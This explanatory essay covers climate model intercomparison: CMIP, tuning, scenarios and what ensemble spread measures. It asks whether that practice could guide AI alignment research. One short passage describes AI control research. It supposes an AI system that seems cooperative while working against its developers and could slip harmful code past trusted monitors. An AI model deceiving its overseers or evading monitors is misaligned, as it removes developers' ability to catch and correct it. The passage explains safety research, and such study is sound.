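# Climate model intercomparison and whether it offers a template for AI alignment research

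## Climate models, projections and the bodies that compare them

Climate model intercomparison is the practice of running many climate models through the same experiments and comparing the results. Climate scientists cannot experiment on the planet and must wait decades to check their forecasts, and they have chosen to keep dozens of models instead of settling on one. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, face a seemingly similar problem. They must judge safety methods before the systems that matter most exist, and they disagree about which methods will work. Judging whether intercomparison could guide them requires some climate science, to understand how it works.

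### What a climate model computes

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, built from physical laws and approximations. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), uses the term for a hierarchy of models, from short energy-balance calculations to simulations that require a supercomputer. Most models in the big international comparisons are simulations that require a supercomputer.

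Such a model divides the Earth into boxes called grid cells. According to Carbon Brief (2018), a climate news and analysis site, the cells are stacked in dozens of layers through the height of the atmosphere and the depth of the ocean, and the model calculates temperature, pressure, humidity and wind speed for each one. Scientists set the outside drivers, such as the amount of greenhouse gas. According to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, the computer then solves the equations of motion and energy in every cell, passes the results to the neighbouring cells and solves again. Each round moves the simulated clock forward one step, and the computer can repeat the process until it has simulated a century.

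The boxes in global models are typically 25 to 300 km across, according to Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, a survey of the field by people who build these models. A cumulus cloud is far smaller, so the equations of motion can't represent it. Modellers instead use a parameterisation, a simplified formula that estimates the average effect of a small process from the large-scale quantities the model computes. *How does a climate model work?*, from the Paris meteorology laboratory LMD, gives an example. For each box of about 100 km, one set of formulas calculates, without representing individual clouds, how much water vapour condenses, what share of the condensed water falls as rain, and what share of that rain evaporates on the way down.

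Smaller boxes would reduce the need for parameterisations. According to *The physical parameterizations of a climate model*, from the Canadian climate research consortium Ouranos, convection, the rising of warm moist air that makes thunderclouds, needs a parameterisation at 100 km but can be calculated directly from the equations at 2 km. Regional models can use 2 km boxes because they cover a limited area. For the whole globe, going from 100 km to 2 km means 2,500 times as many columns of air, and smaller boxes also require shorter time steps.

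Models therefore still rely on these approximations, which strongly affect their results. On balance, clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, with an uncertainty of several watts. Hourdin and colleagues point out that a shift of one watt per square metre in the global energy balance typically changes a simulated planet's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. A 5% error in the cloud effect can therefore shift the simulated temperature by about as much as the planet has warmed since the start of the industrial era.

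### Tuning

Modellers deal with this by tuning, which means choosing values for the poorly known numbers in the parameterisations so that the model's output comes acceptably close to selected observations. One such number is the speed at which ice crystals fall out of high clouds. Nobody can measure one correct value for a box 100 km wide. Raising it thins the simulated ice clouds, so more sunlight gets in and more heat escapes to space. Several groups adjust this speed to bring both flows near the observed 240 watts per square metre, give or take 4.

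Groups tune a model in stages, and may first adjust a single parameterisation on its own, then the whole atmosphere with observed sea temperatures imposed, and finally the full model with atmosphere and ocean coupled. Hourdin and colleagues report a 2014 poll of 23 modelling centres, 22 of which said they adjust parameters to get properties such as the radiation balance right. Seventy per cent rated the net energy flow at the top of the atmosphere as decisive, and the parameters that centres adjusted most often were those for clouds and convection.

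Modellers were divided, however, over the warming of the twentieth century. Thirty-five per cent rated it very important to decisive in developing their model, while 30% would not consider it at all. If a group has tuned its model to the historical record, a good match to that record is weak evidence that the model is right. A model that reacts too strongly to greenhouse gases can still reproduce past warming if it also overestimates the cooling from aerosols, which are fine particles from pollution and other sources. Greenhouse gases will dominate in future, so that model would project too much warming.

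The American model GFDL CM3 shows why developers might be tempted to tune a model to match past warming. It warmed too little over the twentieth century because pollution particles brightened its clouds too strongly. After freezing the design, the developers found in tests that they could make the warming more realistic by lowering the droplet size at which cloud water turns to rain, but the size they needed was smaller than observations support. The version they had submitted for international comparison used a more defensible droplet size and matched the observed warming poorly.

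Modellers cannot tune a model to give whatever answer they like. Some errors persist whatever the adjustment. Many models, for example, produce a spurious second band of heavy tropical rain over the Pacific, on the other side of the equator from the real one. Improving one target also often makes another worse. The more awkward complaint is that modellers rarely disclose how they tune. The international comparison that preceded the 2017 survey did not require centres to document their tuning strategy. Hourdin and colleagues suspect that modellers say little about tuning because they regard it as tinkering more than science, and because some fear giving arguments to people who want to dismiss climate projections.

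### Why two competent groups build different models

Nearly all climate modellers accept the same fundamental physics, but they differ in how they approximate processes that their models can't compute directly. For example, one group may estimate the cloud cover in a grid box with an empirical formula based on humidity and temperature. Another may simulate a single average plume of warm air rising from the surface, and a third may simulate a whole collection of plumes. Each choice is defensible and has its own uncertain parameters to tune. Ouranos identifies these differences in parameterisation as a major source of disagreement between models.

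Budget and purpose also shape a centre's modelling choices. A centre has a fixed amount of computing time and can use it for smaller boxes, for more processes such as chemistry and vegetation, or for longer and more numerous runs. A group focused on European climate may give priority to the heat that the North Atlantic carries northwards, while a group interested in the tropics works harder on convection. These differences are not mistakes that other groups could correct. Hourdin and colleagues call it "vital that this diversity be maintained" because, they argue, the range of tuning choices reflects the actual state of knowledge. They want groups to explain their choices better but do not ask them to converge.

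### Scenarios and projections

A scenario is an assumed path of future emissions and land use. Every model receives it as input, because climate models cannot predict human decisions such as how much coal to burn in 2060. A projection is what a model simulates under a scenario. Because it is conditional on that scenario, a projection of 4°C is not refuted if governments cut emissions below the assumed path and the world warms by 2°C.

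The current set has seven scenarios. In the "very low" scenario, emissions fall fast enough to hold warming close to 1.5°C at the end of the century (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*). Under the highest, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a notice from the IAMC, the consortium of researchers who model energy, land use and the economy together. The same physics can produce both figures because most of the gap comes from differences in what people do.

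Scenarios go out of date as technology, policy and emissions change. The team that designed the new set dropped the very high emissions of the previous one as implausible, because renewable energy had become cheaper, climate policies had been introduced and recent emissions had not followed that path. This lowered the top of the range, but scientists' view of how a given amount of carbon dioxide affects the climate did not change. Readers who mistake scenarios for forecasts often misunderstand this, and Dingley and colleagues mention misleading commentary on the change, some of it from the US president.

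### Forced response and internal variability

Even with a fixed scenario, temperature does not follow a smooth line, because the climate fluctuates even when nothing outside it changes. These fluctuations, such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, are called internal variability. The forced response is the part of the change that outside drivers (greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic eruptions and the sun) cause.

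The forced part of warming over a century is much larger than the part due to internal variability. When Hourdin and colleagues wrote, the planet had warmed by about 1°C since the start of the industrial era, and they estimated that internal variability typically shifts such a figure by ±0.1°C. A perfect model run twice from slightly different starting weather might therefore produce 0.9°C of warming the first time and 1.1°C the second. Because the real world has had only one run, a model that misses the observed warming by a tenth of a degree may have nothing wrong with it, and a group that tunes away that difference is fitting its model to noise.

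### Two measures of sensitivity

To compare models, scientists mostly use two numbers that do not depend on the scenario. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the global warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level, once the climate has settled. Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming after carbon dioxide has risen by 1% a year for 70 years, the point at which it has doubled.

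TCR is the smaller number because the ocean is slow. While the planet warms, the deep ocean keeps drawing heat down from the surface. A simple approximation, which Hourdin and colleagues give for a gradually increasing push on the climate, makes the relation visible:

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa - \lambda}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the warming so far and $F$ is the forcing, the extra heating in watts per square metre. The deep ocean takes up $\kappa$ watts for each degree of warming. The feedback parameter $\lambda$ is negative, and its size is the extra energy that escapes to space for each degree. The forcing in 2003 was about 1.7 and the denominator averages about 2 in models, so the warming comes to about 0.85°C.

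After a doubling of carbon dioxide and a very long wait, the deep ocean stops taking up heat. The $\kappa$ term drops out and leaves

$$\text{ECS} \approx \frac{-F}{\lambda}$$

with $F$ now the forcing from the doubling. Dividing the transient formula by this one gives TCR as a fraction of ECS, namely $-\lambda/(\kappa-\lambda)$. In climate models $\lambda$ runs from −0.6 to −1.8 and $\kappa$ from about 0.5 to 1.2. The middle of both ranges puts the fraction near 0.6. So if ECS is 3°C, which is the IPCC's best estimate, the world would have warmed by roughly 1.8°C when carbon dioxide reached double its starting level, with the remaining 1.2°C still to come. This is a back-of-the-envelope figure, since the formula is linear and the climate is not quite.

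The largest value of $\lambda$ is three times the smallest, so for the same forcing ECS also varies by a factor of three. A good part of that spread comes from the cloud formulas, which determine how each model's clouds change as the surface warms.

### Who does what

Three kinds of organisation share the work, and each leaves something to the others.

Modelling centres, which are mostly national weather services, research institutes and university groups, build the models and decide for themselves which processes to include and how to tune them. More than 30 centres expect to contribute to the current round of comparison, according to Dingley and colleagues, who help run it.

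The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an international collaboration under the World Climate Research Programme, sets the common experiments for climate models. "Coupled" refers to models that join atmosphere and ocean. CMIP's organisers do not build a model themselves. They ask every centre to run certain simulations and recommend the same input data, so that differences in the results point to differences between the models. In *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues describe the job as coordinating community efforts to answer climate science questions.

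The IPCC assesses published research. It "does not conduct its own research, run models or make measurements" (IPCC, 2024). Its author teams judge how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees, and state their level of confidence in each finding. For the sixth assessment, they cited over 66,000 sources. They could cite a paper only if a journal had accepted it by a cut-off date one to three months before they completed the final draft.

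A warming figure in an IPCC report usually depends on the work of several groups. Modelling centres run a CMIP experiment and publish the data, other scientists analyse the output of many centres in a journal article, and IPCC authors weigh that article against other evidence, including some that doesn't come from climate models. Studies of CMIP simulations make up a large part of the research that the IPCC's climate reports synthesise, so CMIP and the IPCC are closely tied even though they are formally separate. CMIP's organisers now put one small set of experiments on a faster schedule so that the results arrive in time for the next assessment. In May 2026, Dingley and colleagues complained mildly that governments had not yet agreed when that assessment would appear.

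### Alignment and alignment agendas

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Developers train these systems more than they program them, and a system that behaves well during training and testing may not behave well afterwards. An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own assumptions about what would make AI systems safe.

Scalable oversight and AI control show how much the assumptions of research agendas can differ. Researchers in scalable oversight want people to be able to judge AI work that they could not check unaided. They might have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer, let a person decide with that help, and train the first system on the decision. They assume that good enough judgements in training will produce a system that also behaves well when nobody is judging it. Researchers in AI control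 start from the possibility that this assumption has already failed, and that a system which seems cooperative is working against its developers. They design safeguards meant to work even then, such as having a weaker but more trusted model read the code that the strong system writes and having people inspect whatever looks most suspicious. They assume that developers can limit what the system is able to do, including its ability to fool the monitors. A finding that a capable system could get harmful code past every available monitor would undermine the main premise of AI control but not that of scalable oversight.

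## How the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project runs a common experiment

In a model intercomparison, the organisers fix the experiments, the input data and the output format, and each group brings its own model. A centre taking part in CMIP has to simulate, for example, an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, but it chooses its own grid, parameterisations and tuning. Dunne and colleagues set no rules even for the spin-up, the long preliminary run in which the simulated ocean settles, although a model that hasn't settled will drift in ways unrelated to the experiment.

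### From AMIP to an open archive

Weather forecasters were already comparing their models this way in the 1970s. According to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, a critical history by Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), climate modellers made only scattered attempts to do the same until 1990, when the World Climate Research Programme endorsed the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP). The US Department of Energy supported AMIP with computers at its Livermore laboratory in California.

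AMIP tested models of the atmosphere alone. Every group simulated 1979 to 1988 with the same solar energy, carbon dioxide, and observed sea temperatures and sea ice. Since no model had to calculate the ocean, errors in the simulated winds or rainfall pointed to the atmosphere model. By 1995, almost every group in the field had taken part, 31 in all, and AMIP had set up 26 subprojects to work out why the results differed.

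CMIP extended the method to coupled models, which calculate the sea temperatures that AMIP had supplied. In the first phase, from 1996, groups tested how well these models simulated the present climate. In the second, from 1997, they raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year, the experiment that defines TCR. Storage was so limited that the organisers collected only monthly averages of a few variables. In 1999 they asked for many more variables, with daily data where possible, and received 12 complete sets.

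The third phase (CMIP3) added emissions scenarios, largely because of a scheduling failure. The IPCC had commissioned 40 scenarios for its 2001 report but approved them only in 2000, and most groups had time to run only two. From then on, CMIP included scenario runs in its own plans. CMIP3 also made its 30 terabytes of data available to any student or researcher. Previously, only a few groups had been able to analyse the results. This made CMIP far more useful, though Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues complain that it also separated the people who analyse models from the people who build them.

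CMIP's success made its next phases very demanding. The designers of CMIP5 (the organisers skipped number four to match the numbering of the IPCC reports) tried to satisfy impact researchers, economists and several other communities as well as climate modellers. The simulations took so much computing and staff time that they blocked other research at the centres. Modellers therefore wanted to loosen the tie to the IPCC for CMIP6. They organised the phase around three scientific questions and moved the scenarios out of the compulsory core.

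The organisers changed which experiments were compulsory, but this didn't work very well. CMIP endorsed 22 specialised projects, known as MIPs, each with its own requests for simulations. Looking back, Dunne and colleagues write that centres saw the combined list as a single demand, and made the pressure worse by trying to finish everything in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment report. The centres still wanted their results included in that report, even when the experiments weren't compulsory.

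### What a centre does in CMIP7

To join the current phase of CMIP, a centre first registers its institution and its model. Registration requires a standard description of the model's components and grids, which a human reviewer checks. Users of earlier phases complained that they had to piece such descriptions together from journal articles, websites and databases.

The centre then runs the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, German for "climate"), a set of eight baseline experiments. CMIP calls the DECK its "entry card", and Dunne and colleagues call it mandatory, but the instructions to modellers only encourage centres to contribute all eight.

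| Experiment | What the centre simulates | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| amip | The atmosphere alone, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice | Finding errors in the atmosphere model |
| piControl | Constant conditions of 1850 | Measuring drift and internal variability |
| historical | The years 1850 to 2021 | Comparing the model with observations |
| 1pctCO2 | Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year | Estimating TCR |
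| abrupt-4xCO2 | Carbon dioxide quadrupling at once | Estimating ECS |
| piClim-control, piClim-anthro, piClim-4xCO2 | The atmosphere above a sea surface fixed at pre-industrial temperatures, with 1850 conditions, present-day human influences or quadrupled carbon dioxide | Measuring the forcing |

The abrupt quadrupling gives an estimate of ECS without thousands of years of simulation. In the notation used above for sensitivity, the net energy $N$ flowing into the planet is roughly

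$$N \approx F + \lambda \Delta T$$

Just after the quadrupling there has been no warming, so $N$ equals the forcing $F$. As the planet warms, $N$ shrinks towards zero. An analyst plots each year's $N$ against that year's warming, fits a straight line and extends it to where $N$ is zero to find the final warming. Quadrupling is two doublings, so half of that warming is an estimate of ECS. The points don't fall exactly on a straight line, and the estimate changes somewhat with the length of the run. CMIP's organisers now recommend runs of 300 years, up from 150.

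The last three experiments are needed because models given the same amount of carbon dioxide trap different amounts of extra heat. They hold the sea surface at a fixed temperature, which prevents most of the warming, so the change in the energy balance is close to the forcing $F$. Analysts can then tell whether a sensitive model has a large forcing or loses unusually little heat as it warms. In CMIP6 these runs were optional and the historical run was a separate requirement, but all of them are now part of the DECK.

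A centre can also choose to give its model the observed concentration of carbon dioxide, or to supply emissions and let the model calculate how much the oceans and plants absorb. Supplying emissions is closer to the questions governments ask, since they regulate emissions, but it makes the models harder to compare. In CMIP6, the carbon dioxide concentrations in emissions-driven models ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high by 2014. Modellers faced a similar problem when they moved from AMIP to coupled models, because each model could now get wrong a quantity that all of them had previously received as an input. Keeping the old atmosphere-only run in the DECK helps analysts find out which part of a model is at fault.

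Modelling centres then prepare their output for the archive, a network of data centres around the world. For every experiment, CMIP asks them to give priority to about 130 variables, such as temperature and rainfall. Each variable goes into its own file, with standard names and units, so that a researcher can use one program to read the output of every model. Files must pass software checks before they can enter the archive. If a modelling centre finds a mistake after publication, it has to record the error publicly, withdraw the file and issue a corrected version.

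### The Assessment Fast Track and the state of the data

Scenarios are still outside the compulsory core. They belong to the Assessment Fast Track, a short list of optional experiments that CMIP wants in time for the next IPCC report. The list also includes ten-year predictions and simulations with only greenhouse gases, only aerosols or only natural influences. Researchers use these simulations to work out how much of the observed warming each influence has caused. A task team proposed the first list in September 2023, and CMIP consulted the modelling centres and the wider community twice before its parent body endorsed the selection in March 2024.

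The specialised projects can now work to their own timetables, and the CMIP panel no longer endorses them. So far, 42 have registered. This approach deals with the overload more realistically than CMIP6 did. The organisers accept that some of the work will follow the IPCC's calendar and try to keep that part small.

CMIP has also automated some of the checking with the Rapid Evaluation Framework, a set of programs that compares a model's output with observations and publishes the results alongside the data. CMIP released the first version in October 2025, using output from older models, and told users not to use it to sort good models from bad ones. A model that simulates Arctic sea ice poorly may still be useful for studying monsoons.

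The Fast Track has been delayed so far. In October 2025 CMIP hoped that centres could start publishing before the end of the year, but the archive was not ready until 4 June 2026, after several postponements. Input data for the first two scenarios also arrived late, and the last files became available in mid-April. About 14 centres had planned to deliver their main simulations by 1 July. The researchers who feed climate projections into models of crops, rivers and health cannot begin without those simulations. In April they wrote to the centres that they had "not yet given up the hope" of contributing to the IPCC report.

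Some CMIP7 data was public by December 2026, but it is unclear how much. Dingley and colleagues expected more than five million gigabytes in total, over 150 times the size of the CMIP3 archive. In mid-November scientists presented results from data already submitted "or on the way", according to EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar notice from a European modelling project. CLIVAR, an international programme on the ocean's role in climate, has planned a January 2027 workshop on the simulations available by then. Scientists who need a large set of models still tend to use older ones. When November 2026 broke temperature records, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler checked the figure against 45 models from about seven years earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal*.

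### Who decides which models exist

CMIP manages the comparison closely but has little control over which models are in it. A centre takes part if it has a model, enough computing time and a reason to do so. Nobody assigns different approaches to clouds to different centres, or commissions a model to cover possibilities missing from existing ones. Climate scientists call the resulting set of models an "ensemble of opportunity" because it consists of whatever models were available.

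In practice, CMIP's work depends on national funders. CMIP has had an international office with full-time staff since 2020, and seven task teams of about a dozen people each have helped plan the current phase. But Dunne and colleagues point out that the modelling centres, the groups that prepare the input data and the archive have no structural funding, and each relies on national grants with different priorities. They think this has been very good for the quality of research, but much less good for producing information on a regular schedule. They also describe an awkward incentive, because modelling centres bear most of the cost while whoever publishes the analysis gets the credit.

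Some climate scientists would prefer permanent institutions to take over the routine projections. Dunne and colleagues take the idea seriously but say no single centre, country or international body yet has the necessary models and infrastructure.

Recent American cuts show one risk of relying on national budgets. In 2025 the Trump administration closed Climate.gov, NOAA's climate information site, after laying off the people who ran it. A former programme director told NPR that most of the data remains on government servers but is hard to find (*Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump*, 2026). She and two former colleagues rebuilt the site outside government, starting with about $280,000 in donations from the public. A further grant should keep it running until at least February 2027.

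Climate.gov explained climate data to the public and did not archive CMIP simulations, so its closure is poor evidence of damage to CMIP. But CMIP is still exposed to the American cuts. PCMDI, the Livermore programme behind AMIP, maintains the software that many centres use to format their output. DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, has listed a "US-Backup" beside its CMIP7 preparations, which looks like a precaution against losing American data. Some data centres also copy one another's files, but not all of them, and CMIP advises modelling groups to keep their own backups. It is less clear how the cuts have affected American modelling centres, though the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado is due to host the main site of the January workshop.

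### When the shared input is wrong

Common inputs make models easier to compare, but an error in one affects every model that uses it. In February 2026 CMIP told centres that the historical ozone data it had distributed the previous autumn contained an error. Someone had noticed that ozone levels jumped between the pre-industrial file and the start of the historical file. The corrected version contained about 10% more ozone, mainly because the gas was distributed differently with height in the stratosphere.

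Ozone absorbs sunlight and traps heat, so the mistake could affect any model that reads ozone from the file instead of calculating it. CMIP's scientific leaders recommended that centres with such models repeat their historical simulations and other baseline runs if possible. They revised part of this advice four days later. Some centres may be unable to repeat their simulations, so the final collection could contain results from both versions of the file. CMIP has asked any centre that runs both to come forward, because comparing the results would show how much the error mattered.

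One version of the emissions files for the first two scenarios also mistakenly omitted all emissions from burning forests and grassland. A volcanic aerosol file for the scenarios was inconsistent with the pre-industrial one by about 10%. PCMDI's *input4MIPs source id CMIP7*, the Livermore programme's register of inputs, lists a fault in the emissions maps for 2022 and 2023, which does not affect historical runs that stop in 2021.

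A comparison of the finished simulations might never have revealed the ozone error. If thirty models use the same faulty file, it can push them all in the same direction, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that they are right. People caught these mistakes because the files were public and users could report problems openly. The differences between models also do not reflect uncertainty about the shared inputs. Nobody knows exactly how much soot and sulphur people emitted in 1920, but all the models use the same estimate.

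### Replacing the highest scenario

The most public dispute about a shared input concerns the scenario RCP8.5 and its CMIP6 successor, SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 is the forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible and replaced it for CMIP7 with a lower scenario named High (*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, 2026). They also revised the bottom of the range, because emissions had not fallen in the 2020s as many of the old low scenarios assumed.

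Critics say the change should have come long ago. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. has argued for years that researchers relied too heavily on RCP8.5. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, calculates that fossil fuels would release 7,380 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 under SSP5-8.5 and 3,438 billion under the final version of High. He objects that the old scenarios served for 15 years as official reference points in research and policy, so studies measured future damage against a world that was not going to happen. He also says CMIP7 found SSP3-7.0, a somewhat lower scenario, implausible, but the passage Dingley and colleagues quote from the scenario paper names only SSP5-8.5.

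High-emissions scenarios are scientifically useful even if they are unlikely. Van Vuuren and colleagues keep one to explore the most serious climate risks. Strong forcing also produces a response that stands out from internal variability, and widely separated scenarios make it easier to see how models react to different levels of forcing. The DECK experiment that instantly quadruples carbon dioxide is one of the most useful modellers have, though nobody expects such a change.

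Pielke's objection is much stronger against studies of economic damage, flooding or crop losses that present the highest scenario as what will happen without new climate policies. For those studies, the likelihood of the emissions matters a great deal. CMIP adds to the problem because a common experiment needs a stable scenario. Dozens of centres have to run it, and other researchers then spend years using the results, so a scenario can stay in use long after its assumptions have failed.

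The new designers have tried to prevent a repeat. In the High scenario, governments roll back existing climate policies. In Medium, they keep the policies of 2025, and the designers warn that even this should not be taken as the most likely outcome. But CMIP has asked centres to run High and Very Low first, because together they span the range and other research groups need early data. People studying crops and floods will therefore get their first new projections from the two extremes of what the designers consider plausible.

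## What the spread of an ensemble measures

In a chart of CMIP projections, the lines run close together today and lie several degrees apart by 2100. A multi-model ensemble is a set of simulations of the same experiment by different models, and the ensemble spread is the distance between its members. The spread partly reflects uncertainty about future warming, but it mixes several kinds of uncertainty, and nobody chose the models to measure any of them.

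### Three sources of spread

Two lines in the fan can differ because the models ran different scenarios (scenario uncertainty), because they respond differently to the same scenario (model uncertainty), or because events such as El Niños occur in different years in each simulation (internal variability). Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, estimated how much each contributes, using 15 CMIP3 models that had all run the same three scenarios.

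They fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 simulated temperature records from 1950 to 2099. The curve stands for the forced response, and the wiggles around it stand for internal variability. They then split the total variance $T$ (variance is the average squared distance from the mean) at each future date $t$ into three parts:

$$T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)$$

$V$ is the variance of the wiggles, averaged over the models. $M$ is the variance between the models' curves within one scenario, averaged over the three scenarios. For $S$, Hawkins and Sutton averaged the models' curves within each scenario and took the variance of the three averages.

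For example, suppose two models warm by 1.5 and 2.5°C in a low scenario, and by 3 and 5°C in a high one. The variance between the models is 0.25 in the low scenario and 1 in the high one, so $M$ is about 0.63. The scenario averages are 2 and 4°C, so $S$ is 1. In the CMIP3 models, ten-year averages of global temperature fluctuate by only about 0.05°C, so $V$ is 0.0025. The choice of scenario accounts for about 60% of the total variance, and the difference between the models for nearly all the rest.

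The shares depend on how far ahead one looks. Lehner, Deser and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020). The table gives their results for local temperature in 21 CMIP6 models, averaged over the globe. Internal variability is the share that remains after the other sources are counted.

| Decade | Internal variability | Model | Scenario |
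|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

Scenarios barely matter at first because future emissions take decades to make a visible difference. Internal variability stays about the same size, while model and scenario uncertainty grow larger than it. Hawkins and Sutton also compared the total uncertainty with the expected warming since 2000, and found the ratio lowest about 40 years ahead. By then the warming is large compared with natural fluctuations, but the scenarios have not yet diverged much.

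For rainfall, by contrast, internal variability dominates the uncertainty everywhere in the first decade in the newer models, and the emissions scenario remains unimportant in most places all century. Internal variability still accounts for over 70% of the uncertainty in winter rain and snow near Seattle in the 2090s, so a planner there would learn little from knowing which emissions path the world will follow.

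Research can reduce only some of this uncertainty. Better models could reduce $M$. Starting a forecast from the observed state of the ocean might reduce $V$ for a decade or so, but chaos prevents any reduction further ahead. $S$ depends on what people do. Hawkins and Sutton therefore argued that investment in climate science could greatly reduce the uncertainty in projections for the next few decades. The spread has not narrowed so far. Lehner and colleagues found more model uncertainty in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, because the newer models covered a wider range of climate sensitivities.

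The scenario share also depends on which scenarios the organisers picked. Nobody has assigned them probabilities, so their average isn't a best estimate. Now that CMIP7 has lowered its highest scenario, the same calculation will tend to give a smaller $S$, even if knowledge of the climate hasn't improved.

### Running one model many times

If the Atlantic happens to warm naturally for thirty years in one simulation, the smooth curve bends to follow it, and the calculation wrongly counts that warming as part of the model's response to greenhouse gases.

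Researchers can avoid this with an initial-condition ensemble, in which they run one model many times under the same scenario and change only the starting state, often by a tiny amount. The simulated weather soon diverges, so each run has its own sequence of warm and cool years. Averaging the runs cancels most of these fluctuations and leaves the forced response. The variance between the runs measures internal variability without a fitted curve.

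In *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, Deser, Lehner and colleagues describe a collection of such ensembles from seven models, with 16 to 100 runs each. Lehner and colleagues used it to check the older method. They took the runs of one model, treated each as if it came from a different model, and fitted the usual curves. Since there was only one model, the model uncertainty should have been zero. For global temperature, this false model uncertainty peaked at about 10% of the total uncertainty, around 2020. For the British Isles, it reached between 10% and 50%, depending on the model. The original results therefore hold up well for the globe, but for a small region, weather accounts for some of the apparent disagreement between models.

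Even with large ensembles, the size of internal variability is uncertain because it differs between models. Internal variability's share of the uncertainty in near-term global temperature was almost 50 percentage points higher in the most variable of the seven models than in the least variable. The observed record is short, so it is hard to tell which model is right.

When a group tunes a climate model, it settles on one value for, say, the speed at which ice crystals fall, although other values might match the observations about as well. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, researchers instead run the same model with many combinations of such values to see how much its warming changes. The project climateprediction.net has run tens of thousands of versions of one model this way.

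The researchers know exactly what they have varied and by how much, but every version shares the same equations and grid. Changing the ice-crystal speed can't turn one group's formula for clouds into another's. Climate scientists call uncertainty about how to build the model structural uncertainty, and it appears only when different groups build different models. CMIP's spread contains both parameter and structural uncertainty. Lehner and colleagues point out that nobody can separate the two, since that would take perturbed-parameter ensembles from many of the models.

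### The trouble with an ensemble of opportunity

CMIP uses whatever models the modelling centres submit. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007) explain in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* that this sampling is neither systematic nor random, so the distribution of results is arbitrary. It can change from one round of CMIP to the next even if knowledge of the climate stays the same. The spread would be a fair estimate of structural uncertainty if CMIP's organisers had drawn 30 models at random from all those that competent scientists could defend, but they have no way to do that.

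In CMIP3, the highest scenario appeared to have a narrower range of warming in 2100 than the two lower ones, even though differences between models normally grow with the warming. In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) found that this was because fewer models had run the highest scenario. When they compared only the models that had run all three, the ranges for the lower scenarios shrank considerably.

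Tebaldi and Knutti also give a reason to expect the spread to be too small. Each centre normally submits its best model, not one chosen to explore the edge of what is plausible. Once a group is satisfied with its model, it rarely looks for other parameters that fit the past equally well but predict a different future. The ensemble is therefore a collection of best guesses. If thirty doctors each give a best estimate of how long a patient will live, their answers will probably span a narrower range than any one of them considers possible.

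Tebaldi and Knutti's main evidence was climate sensitivity. The models that centres submitted at the time had an equilibrium climate sensitivity between about 2.0 and 4.5°C. Studies that used simpler models, perturbed-parameter ensembles and evidence from past climates gave a substantial probability to values above 4.5°C, and some went to 6°C or more. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the models' range probably covers "a minimum rather than the full range of uncertainty". Hawkins and Sutton likewise warned that each of their own three estimates was probably a lower limit.

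The spread does not reveal errors in the input data that all the models share, or processes that every model leaves out.

The lower-bound reading is persuasive as an account of how modellers work, but it need not hold. A spread can also be too wide, so whether a particular spread is too narrow or too wide has to be tested. A centre can submit a model that conflicts with observations, and one such model can widen the range by a degree. Several CMIP6 models have a higher climate sensitivity than any in CMIP5, and climate scientists have argued over whether to give them equal weight. CMIP's participants have also become more varied. Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count over 84 models from at least 43 institutes, some of them newer groups running adapted versions of other centres' models.

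### Does reality sit in the middle, or somewhere in the crowd?

Any such test needs an assumption about how the models relate to the real climate. Climate scientists have used two, often without saying which. An IPCC expert meeting in Boulder in 2010 presented both together, and Annan and Hargreaves (2011) reproduce its wording in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*.

In the truth-plus-error reading, each model comes "from a distribution centered around the truth". A model is like a thermometer with a random fault. One reads slightly high and the next slightly low, and the average of many is very accurate. If $\sigma$ is the typical error of one model and there are $n$ models with unrelated errors, the typical error of their average is

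$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the indistinguishable reading, the real climate is one more draw from the same distribution as the models. Someone who saw 30 simulated climates and the real one, all without labels, couldn't pick out the real one. The average of the models then settles on the centre of the distribution, but reality needn't be at the centre. It is typically a distance $\sigma$ away, as any single model is. The average itself misses the centre by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the two variances add up, so the typical error of the average is

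$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With 30 models and $\sigma = 1$, the error of the average is 0.18 under the truth-plus-error reading and 1.02 under the indistinguishable reading. Under the second reading, ten thousand more models would only reduce the error to about 1. A single model has a larger typical error of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, because the model and reality each lie about 1 from the centre, in unrelated directions.

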